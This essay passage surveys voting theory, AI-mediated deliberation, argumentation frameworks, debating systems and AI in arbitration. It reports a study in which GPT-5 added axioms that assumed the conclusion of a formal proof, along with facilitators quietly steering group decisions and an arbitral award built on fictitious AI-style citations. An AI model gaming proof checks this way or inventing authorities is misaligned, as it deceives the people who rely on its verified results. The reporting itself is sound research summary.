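More facts could still change some people's minds about which standard to use. If a high-risk label leads to jail, a false positive takes away someone's freedom. Chouldechova notes that some agencies instead use such scores to decide who gets extra support, and a false positive then does much less harm.

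The data also contain a judgment of the kind Putnam had in mind, about what counts as "reoffending". ProPublica counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. Arrests are only an indirect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same behaviour, the records exaggerate the difference in base rates. A tool can then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overestimating how many Black defendants will commit crimes.

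### Arrow's theorem

People who can't agree on a standard might vote. Suppose three county commissioners have to choose between keeping the risk tool as it is (A), adjusting it to equalize the error rates (B) and abandoning it (C). They rank the options as follows:

1. The first commissioner prefers A to B and B to C.
2. The second prefers B to C and C to A.
3. The third prefers C to A and A to B, because she thinks the tool should go but that treating the races differently would be even worse.

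Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option they choose, a majority would rather have another one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in what has become their standard form:

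- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no single person whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

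If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The theorem rules out a general method for turning any set of rankings into a consistent group ranking on these terms, much as undecidability in logic rules out a method that answers every question in a class. For many particular groups, majority voting still produces a consistent ranking. Getting around the theorem requires giving up one of its conditions or collecting more information than rankings contain.

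One way to avoid cycles is to rely on people's preferences having some structure. Suppose the commissioners are choosing how much to spend on parks, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median voter's favourite amount, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. This doesn't help the commissioners with the risk tool, because no ordering of A, B and C along a line gives all three commissioners preferences of this shape.

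Another way is to give up independence. The Borda count, which Ramon Llull proposed in the thirteenth century, gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. But voters can exploit it. Suppose three people rank four options, with four points for first place and one for last. Two rank B first and A second, and the third ranks A first and B second. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the third voter dishonestly moves B to last place, B drops to 9 and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

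Voters can also grade the options, for example as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". Ranking the options by their median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But if people don't mean roughly the same thing by the grades, a version of the impossibility returns. Finally, one can measure how strongly each person feels and add up the results. Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of feeling is not enough unless different people's feelings can also be compared on a single scale, which Arrow thought made no sense.

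These are all reasonable methods, but they can pick different winners from the same voters, so people who dislike a result can dispute the rule. A vote can still end a dispute with a binding verdict if the parties accept the rule in advance.

### The Habermas Machine

Discussion before a vote may help, since there is evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the orderly pattern Black described. But discussions are slow and hard to run with many people, and a team at Google DeepMind tried using AI to mediate them.

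Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It worked like this:

1. About five people each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
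2. A language model drafted many possible statements of what the group had in common.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose which drafts to show.
4. The participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the participants ranked those too.

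The voting rule uses only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. The designers chose a rule that prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example. That method violates Arrow's independence condition.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one of them, participants preferred the system's statements 56 percent of the time over those written by other participants who had trained as mediators and could earn a bonus for writing a winning statement.

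The researchers also measured whether people moved closer together. They scored each group by the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer, so hearing the other side doesn't explain the change by itself. But people also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the method of mediation may have mattered more than the AI.

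In a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly took place in 2023 and used a version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models could mediate.

### Does agreement show that the group is right?

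The Habermas Machine could not check facts. Tessler and Evans's team write that its designers deliberately set aside the substance of people's opinions and focused on combining them fairly. If everyone in a group believed the same false statistic, the system could repeat it in a statement that everyone endorsed. People may also endorse a statement without changing their views, because it describes their disagreement fairly.

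Researchers can test how well agreement tracks the truth by giving groups a question with a known answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw only some of the ratings, which favored a different candidate for each member, so they had to share what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that was not given the answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wrote to members privately in half of these groups and to everyone in the other half.

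All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33 percent). With a facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did so (57 percent), whether the facilitator's messages were private or public.

The facilitator also made groups more likely to agree. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes correspond to 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with public ones. Subtracting the groups that were right leaves, in the same order, 8, 11 and 12 groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, a difference small enough to be chance. Among unanimous groups, 65 percent were right without a facilitator, compared with 70 percent with private messages and 68 percent with public ones. The facilitator helped many more groups reach the right answer, but mostly by helping more groups agree. A unanimous vote was therefore only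 slightly better evidence of a right answer with the facilitator than without it.

Questions of value have no answer key. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measurements of who spoke and how much showed no improvement. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

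The significance of this steering depends on one's view of what agreement about values is for. If some moral views are correct regardless of what people think, agreement is weak evidence for them, since majorities in many societies once accepted slavery. Another view is that a decision is legitimate when people reach it through a fair process. Agreement then matters more, but it has to come from the participants' own reasons, and a facilitator that quietly moves the result undermines it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a related objection, that a system built to maximize agreement has the wrong goal, to a critic named Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

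AI can also help people argue better without pushing them to agree. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel 2026), some participants thought through their own views before a group discussion, using a chatbot instructed to structure their thinking without directing it. Across 391 groups, those who had used the chatbot had better discussions by a standard measure that rewards behavior such as justifying claims and respecting counterarguments. The effect was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, and was largest in groups that disagreed.

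Others are trying to make the combining step fairer. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes that when the Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts, any faction should be able to block a share of them roughly equal to its share of the group. A minority could then block the drafts it finds least acceptable, but it could not impose its own.

An AI's statement is also harder to check when the group is larger. Five people can easily see whether it reflects what they wrote, but nobody can easily check a statement drawn from a thousand opinions, some of which the AI may have invented. Tessler and Evans's team suggest splitting people into small groups, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in stages, so that people can inspect every step. They also suggest having other AI systems criticize the statement or debate it.

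## Can arguments that are not proofs be computed?

Votes and AI mediators combine people's conclusions. When people try to change each other's minds, they also give reasons, and few of those reasons are proofs. Suppose a doctor sees a child with a fever and a red rash during a measles outbreak and concludes that the child has measles. She withdraws that conclusion when she learns that the child has been vaccinated, then returns to it when the clinic tells her that it let that batch of vaccine get too warm. She reasoned well at every stage, although each new fact reversed her conclusion.

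The doctor's argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but further information can overturn it. Most arguments in medicine, law, politics and daily life are defeasible. In a deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added.

### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that "premises" and "conclusion" are too few categories to describe such reasoning. In his scheme, the doctor's argument has five parts:

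- The claim is that the child has measles.
- The data are the fever and the rash.
- The warrant is the general rule that takes her from the data to the claim. Here it is that a child with these symptoms during an outbreak usually has measles.
- The qualifier is "probably".
- The rebuttal is an exception that would cancel the claim, such as "unless the child has had the vaccine".

People usually leave the warrant unstated until someone asks for it. If a challenger then questions the warrant itself, the speaker has to offer backing for it (*Toulmin's Warrants*, 2002). The doctor might cite records of earlier outbreaks, while a lawyer would cite a statute. Toulmin concluded that different fields have different standards for a good argument.

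Also in 1958, the Belgian scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published *The New Rhetoric*. They pointed out that a proof is correct whoever reads it, whereas a speaker addresses an argument to a particular audience and has to start from what that audience already accepts. The doctor's records might convince a colleague but not parents who distrust the clinic. A speaker can try to address all reasonable people, whom Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca called the universal audience, but speakers disagree about who counts as reasonable. An argument's strength may therefore depend on who is listening, which complicates any attempt to compute it.

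### The Tortoise's objection

One response is to turn the warrant into a premise, which makes the argument a deduction. Philosophers sometimes do this with very controversial arguments. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) contains results about Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which the proof assistants Isabelle and Lean have both checked. A sceptic can accept every step and still reject one of Gödel's axioms, such as the axiom that necessary existence is a "positive" property.

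The English logician Lewis Carroll, better known for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described a deeper problem in a short dialogue from 1895, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple piece of geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

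The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, and says Achilles now needs D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he needs E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million more to come.

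The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to apply a rule of inference, and adding the rule to the list of premises does not apply it. Lean's kernel avoids the regress because its programmers wrote it to apply the rules. A person, however, can refuse a step no matter how many premises are listed. This seldom matters in mathematics, because hardly anyone refuses the rules of elementary logic, but people refuse warrants like the doctor's all the time, often with good reason.

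### Computing which arguments stand

A different approach is to leave the arguments as they are and calculate which ones survive the objections. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995) showed how to do this without examining their contents. He was trying to capture the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

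Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends all of them. Dung then defines a cautious answer and a bolder one:

- To find the cautious answer, the grounded extension, start with an empty set. Add every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until nothing changes. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers.
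- The bolder answer, a preferred extension, is any admissible set that cannot take in more arguments and remain admissible. There may be several.

In the measles case, let A be the argument about the spoiled vaccine, B the argument that the vaccine rules out measles, and C the original diagnosis. A attacks B, and B attacks C. Nothing attacks A, so the first round adds it. A attacks the only attacker of C, so the second round adds C. The third round adds nothing, so A and C are accepted and B is rejected, which matches the doctor's conclusion. The bolder method gives the same answer.

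The two methods give different results when arguments attack each other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, so he was presumably a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so he presumably was not. Each argument has an attacker, so the cautious method adds nothing in its first round. Its grounded extension is empty, and it accepts neither argument. But each argument counterattacks its attacker, so each is admissible on its own. The bolder method therefore produces two preferred extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and gives no reason to choose between them.

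### Who supplies the attacks?

A computer can find the grounded extension quickly, even for thousands of arguments. But people first have to list the arguments and say which attack which, and the result depends heavily on what they put down. In an example of Dung's, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking peace talks. The first blames her government because it does not recognize his. The second replies that his government doesn't recognize hers either, so their arguments attack each other, like the two about Nixon. Then the first says that her government is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own government's refusal. If the exchange ends there, he wins, because the grounded extension contains both of his arguments and not hers.

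The first speaker wins only because nobody answered his last remark. Suppose the second speaker denies that her government is terrorist, and we let the accusation and the denial attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty again. People usually deny accusations, so in a real dispute the cautious method will often accept nothing important.

Attacks in Dung's framework also can't be partial. In the Rootclaim debate, the two sides disagreed about how much Wilf's objection weakened the evidence from the market, and the framework can't represent that.

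One way to break a deadlock between arguments is to add preferences, so that an attack fails if its target is preferred to the attacker. If a doctor trusts laboratory tests more than symptoms, a negative test defeats a diagnosis based on symptoms, and the diagnosis does not defeat the test. This works only for people who share the ranking. Even then, a ranking of single steps does not determine how to rank whole arguments. Suppose one argument takes a very doubtful step and then a very reliable one, while its rival takes a fairly reliable step and then a fairly doubtful one. Logicians sometimes compare each argument's weakest step, as Leibniz did with his balance of reasons, and then the second argument wins. They sometimes compare only the last steps, and then the first wins.

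Another remedy is to give arguments numerical strengths between 0 and 1. In a common scheme called QuAD, each attacker multiplies the strength of its target by 1 minus the attacker's own strength, and supporters raise it in a similar way. If A, B and C in the measles case all start at 0.5, the results are:

- A has no attackers and stays at 0.5.
- B falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- C falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

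Dung's method restored C completely, but here C ends up weaker than it began because A is only half convincing. If A had a strength of 0.9, C would recover to 0.475.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) used QuAD to rank the arguments in two collections of debates, one taken from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The collections did not include starting strengths, which QuAD needs, so they started every argument at 0.5. That treats all the speakers alike, but it also lets a side improve its position by making more arguments, however poor they are.

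Preferences and weights make a disagreement more precise. Two people can discover that they accept the same arguments and differ over one number. But the calculation cannot determine what that number should be, and in many disputes the number is most of what people are arguing about.

### Cyc

A program that supplied its own warrants and exceptions would need a great deal of knowledge about the world. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write this knowledge down by hand, in a logical language. He wanted the facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) describes the project as a direct continuation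 of the work of Aristotle and Leibniz.

Cyc could draw conclusions that required common sense. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule is a warrant in Toulmin's sense, and a defence lawyer could point to exceptions.

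In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to need at least 250,000 rules, and probably twice as many. He also predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). That never happened. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and judges the project a failure. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus is more sympathetic and credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Wolfram calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it.

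Even a finished Cyc would have had trouble with disputes. Lenat's team could not keep all the rules consistent, so they divided them into contexts that were allowed to conflict. This let Cyc store what each side of a controversy believes but gave it no way to choose between the sides.

### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater, which the company began in 2012, got its arguments from newspapers instead. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, explain how it worked:

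1. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or opposed the motion.
2. It added general arguments that people had written in advance for types of motion. For a proposal to ban something, for example, it could warn about a black market.
3. It listed claims that its opponent might make and prepared a reply to each. During the debate it turned the opponent's speech into text, checked which claims had come up and used the matching replies.
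4. It removed repetition, grouped the remaining material by theme and assembled a speech from a template.

In February 2019, Project Debater argued against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, over whether to subsidize preschools. The winner would be whoever won over more of the audience, and Nature Asia reports that Natarajan won. Slonim and colleagues point out that this measure is crude, because 79 percent of the audience already agreed with Project Debater's side before the debate. It could therefore win over at most 21 percent, while Natarajan could win over 87 percent.

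In a more careful test, people rated speeches on 78 motions without knowing who or what had written them. Fifteen people read each opening speech and scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good one. Project Debater beat every other automatic system and came fairly close to expert human debaters. In a second test, twenty people per motion read Project Debater's opening speech, a human's reply and Project Debater's second speech. Their average agreement that the system was performing decently was 4 or more on 50 of the 78 motions. In its worst mistakes, it showed no grasp of what a debate was about. For example, on a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it brought in arguments about livestock.

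The ratings in these tests measured how an audience received the speeches, not whether the motions were right. Slonim and colleagues write that there is no agreed measure of who has won a debate. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca would have expected speeches to be judged by their audience, but a speech that argues for a bad policy can still be rated 5.

In 2021, Slonim and colleagues thought humans were still better at debating than machines. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models score 631 speeches from the Project Debater evaluation. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people had, though they gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Five of the best models then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so the result doesn't show whether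 people would prefer them too.

### Verdicts from language models

A language model can read an argument in ordinary prose and give an opinion on it at once, without anyone first writing millions of rules or drawing up a list of attacks. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested such opinions on 2,186 questions from six collections of real disputes, including US Supreme Court cases, public debates with audience votes and discussions about whether to delete Wikipedia articles. They removed the outcomes and asked the model to predict them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted what the judges, audience or editors had decided 74.4 percent of the time. The test did not measure whether those decisions were correct.

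Han and colleagues also tried combining models with a calculation. One model wrote arguments from each speaker's point of view and estimated their strengths, a second model gave an initial probability for the outcome, and a formula closely related to QuAD combined them. This raised accuracy to 78.4 percent. But when they replaced the initial probability with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8 percent, hardly better than DeepSeek alone. The second model's estimate had scored 77 percent by itself, so most of the improvement came from another unexplained estimate, and the calculation added little. An earlier hybrid system did worse than the model alone, at about 65 percent.

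The calculation does make a verdict easier to challenge, because it shows which arguments decided it. In a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the hybrid correctly predicted a win for the side in favour, with a score of 0.526. If two rebuttals had been given no weight, the score would have been 0.492 and the prediction would have flipped. A critic can see this and ask why the model weighted those rebuttals as it did.

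Once the arguments and the attacks between them are written down, an ordinary program, rather than a language model, should calculate which arguments stand. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,440 formal problems about which arguments stand and how to change the result. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completely solved 82.4 percent of them. They did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

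A model can also translate an argument into logic for a program to check, which gives more than an opinion. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other everyday sources. On average, about 41 percent of the premises it wrote down were unstated in the original text. The system could make a non-deductive argument deductive by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true."

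This is the premise C that Achilles offered the Tortoise, and adding it makes almost any argument valid. "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" becomes valid once we add that if his dog bit me, all dogs are vicious. The program will then approve the argument whether or not it is any good. The translation is still useful because it states the doubtful step explicitly, so a reader can reject it.

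A model can also add a premise that the original problem doesn't contain. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, on translating 303 reasoning problems from English into Lean and proving the answers. When the models translated and proved in a single step, the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. When the models had to commit to a translation before proving the answer, GPT-5 sometimes added axioms to complete the proof. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, it assumed the conclusion. Comparing the first translation with the version used in the proof exposed these additions. Mistranslations were harder to catch. DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the model used to review translations missed the error.

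Newer models are still poor at spotting such errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding where formal statements departed from their informal sources. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in only 4.5 percent of the statements that had two or more.

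Models are much better at spotting errors in an argument's formal structure, but still not fully reliable. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted 404 defects, such as circular support, in argument diagrams that people had drawn. Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all of them. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct diagrams, sometimes because it misread an exception that blocks an argument as a reason that supports it. It changed its verdict on about 6 percent of the correct diagrams when asked the same question again. A simple program finds the same defects in about a millisecond and never raises a false alarm. Bąba and Chudziak recommend using such programs for everything they can check, and using models, and finally people, to judge whether a diagram represents what the original author meant.

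## What happens when machines apply rules and decide legal disputes?

Lenat's team had to think up the warrants that Cyc reasoned with, but in law, legislators have already written down many of the warrants. When a statute gives conditions and a consequence, a programmer can try to translate it into code that a computer can apply to the facts of a case.

### A statute as a program

A group at Imperial College London did this for much of the British Nationality Act 1981, the law on who is a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned it into about 150 rules, each consisting of a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it. Slightly simplified, their rule for section 1(1) is:

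```
x acquires British citizenship on date y
    if x was born in the UK
    and x was born on date y
    and y is after or on commencement
    and x has a parent who, on date y,
        is a British citizen or is settled in the UK
```

"Commencement" is 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force. Suppose Anna was born in Leeds in March 1984, and someone asks whether she became a citizen at birth. The program works backwards from the question. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches, puts Anna in place of x, and treats each condition as a further question. It answers the first three from the facts on file. For the last, it looks for rules about how Anna's mother could have become a citizen. If it runs out of rules and facts, it prompts the user for the answer. It can then list every rule and fact it relied on, so anyone who disputes the result can see what to challenge.

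The method can also handle some defeasible arguments. Under section 1(2), officials must presume that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The program applies the presumption whenever it can't prove the contrary, so it may have to withdraw its conclusion if someone later identifies the parents.

Other conditions are harder. A foreigner who applies for naturalisation must be "of good character", and the Act has no rule for deciding who is. The program can only ask the user, who makes the difficult decision and types "yes" or "no".

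### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why every set of legal rules will contain such gaps. He imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have a core of clear cases and an edge where competent speakers disagree, a feature Hart later called "open texture". Better drafting can change which cases are unclear but can't eliminate them, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. Hart thought that a judge has to choose in these cases, and that logic doesn't determine the choice.

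The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that even the core is less certain than Hart supposed. He asked what a judge should do if some patriots wanted to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, a program that matches words to facts could go wrong even where the words are clear.

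A supporter of automating the law can answer that most cases aren't borderline. Nobody doubts that Leeds is in the UK or that March 1984 came after January 1983. Hart himself insisted that rules work well in the great mass of ordinary cases. A correct program would decide those cases cheaply and treat applicants with the same relevant facts the same way, which tired officials don't always do.

That is a good argument for automating routine administration, but a weaker one for automating disputes. People seldom pay lawyers to fight over a clear case, so a disproportionate share of the cases that reach court are borderline. Even section 1(1) can produce such cases, because a parent is "settled" only if he or she is "ordinarily resident" in the UK, and British judges have argued over that phrase for generations. In 1982, for example, students from overseas had to go to the House of Lords to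 establish that people who had come to Britain to study could count as ordinarily resident there. Local councils had refused them grants on the opposite reading. The dispute was over which reading was right, and a program could have applied either one without error.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out automatically when a condition is met. The betting site Polymarket uses smart contracts to let people trade on future events. In 2025 it offered a market on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit by 30 June. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion. The market would pay out on "yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in a suit by that date, as determined by a consensus of credible reporting.

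On 24 June Zelenskyy wore a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt to a NATO summit in The Hague. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Others thought the jacket looked more like military or casual wear. The menswear writer Derek Guy said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. By then people had traded more than $200 million on the question.

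The contract can transfer money without anyone's help, but it can't look at a jacket. For that, Polymarket relies on a separate system called UMA, which works like this:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. If nobody objects within a short period, the contract accepts the answer and pays out.
3. An objector must also put down a deposit. After repeated objections, the question goes to a vote of people who hold UMA's digital token.
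4. The token holders vote in secret, with more votes for those who have committed more tokens. Those who end up in the minority lose a small part of their stake, and those in the majority gain.

The last step rewards people for voting with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. UMA's designers expect this to produce true answers because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to converge on. If the question is who won an election, each voter expects the others to name the real winner. But if the question contains an ambiguous word, a voter has to guess how the others will read it, and guessing what the largest token holders want may pay better than looking carefully at the photographs.

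In July the token holders decided that he had not worn a suit, and the contract paid the people who had bet on "no". The losers objected that mainstream reporters had called it a suit, which was the test they had been promised. Polymarket said there had been no consensus. Critics also pointed out that large token holders could bet on a market and then vote on its outcome. Earlier that year, in a dispute about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, one holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

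The vote ended the dispute with a binding verdict, but it didn't get the parties to agree, and there may have been no correct answer. The automatic part of the contract worked as designed, so the parties didn't have to trust each other to pay, but they still had to trust whoever decided what "suit" meant.

### The AI arbitrator

Unlike a logic program, a language model can interpret a vague word without asking the user. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that provides arbitrators for private disputes, now uses AI to draft decisions, called awards. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the service on 3 November 2025. The service handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and only if both parties opt in. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA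 trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that no major arbitral institution had used AI to generate awards before.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* gives the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises this material, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on it for the human arbitrator.
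4. It analyses each key issue, and the human arbitrator edits the summaries of the issues and gives feedback on the analyses.
5. It drafts an award, which the human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

The parties don't see the analyses or the draft award, so they can't tell how much the human changed. The AAA insists that a human always decides. But *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the AAA's chief technology officer as saying, "The whole concept of an AI arbitrator is to let the AI lead". Both descriptions could be accurate. The arbitrator signs the award in every case, but has really made a decision only if they reread the evidence rather than skimming the draft.

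Research on criminal courts gives some reason to expect that people will not simply defer to machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores such as COMPAS and found that judges often override them and that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. A draft award is more tempting to accept, though, because it gives the arbitrator both a decision and an explanation, while a judge who receives a risk score still has to produce both.

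The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator makes decisions 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed the same figures to early testing. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA also said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger time saving. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent to its use.

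### An award with invented authorities

A Quebec court has had to decide what to do when an arbitrator appears to have let AI do too much. A care home in Montreal claimed about $1.2 million from the public health service for beds it had kept available. Their agreement required the home to give written notice of a dispute within 90 days. The health service refused payment in 2021, but the home did not give notice until 2024. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

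The care home and its trade association asked a judge to annul the award. They argued first that the 90-day limit broke a rule of Quebec law against shortening limitation periods by contract. The Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Justice Martin Sheehan held that a mistake by the arbitrator on this point would not be a reason to annul the award. Parties who choose arbitration accept the arbitrator's mistakes, and a court may not reopen the merits of an award even if it is "surprising, or even legally tenuous".

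Sheehan accepted their second argument. The arbitrator had cited one article, three court judgments and one arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the judgments and the award did not exist. The reference numbers for the judgments led to unrelated cases. Sheehan had no direct evidence of how the arbitrator had written the award, and the health service argued that he needed an expert to conclude that AI was involved. Sheehan held that the balance of probabilities was enough. Since every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

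The court therefore annulled an award that may well have been right, though it would have let a wrong one stand. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, so a new arbitrator could reach the same conclusion using real cases. The court's position makes sense because the parties had accepted the risk that the person they had chosen from a list of ten would judge badly, but had not agreed to let somebody or something else judge in his place.

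Sheehan wrote that arbitrators may use research assistants and get help with citations if they keep responsibility for the reasons. He added that a minor use of AI, or a false reference on a minor point, might not justify annulment.

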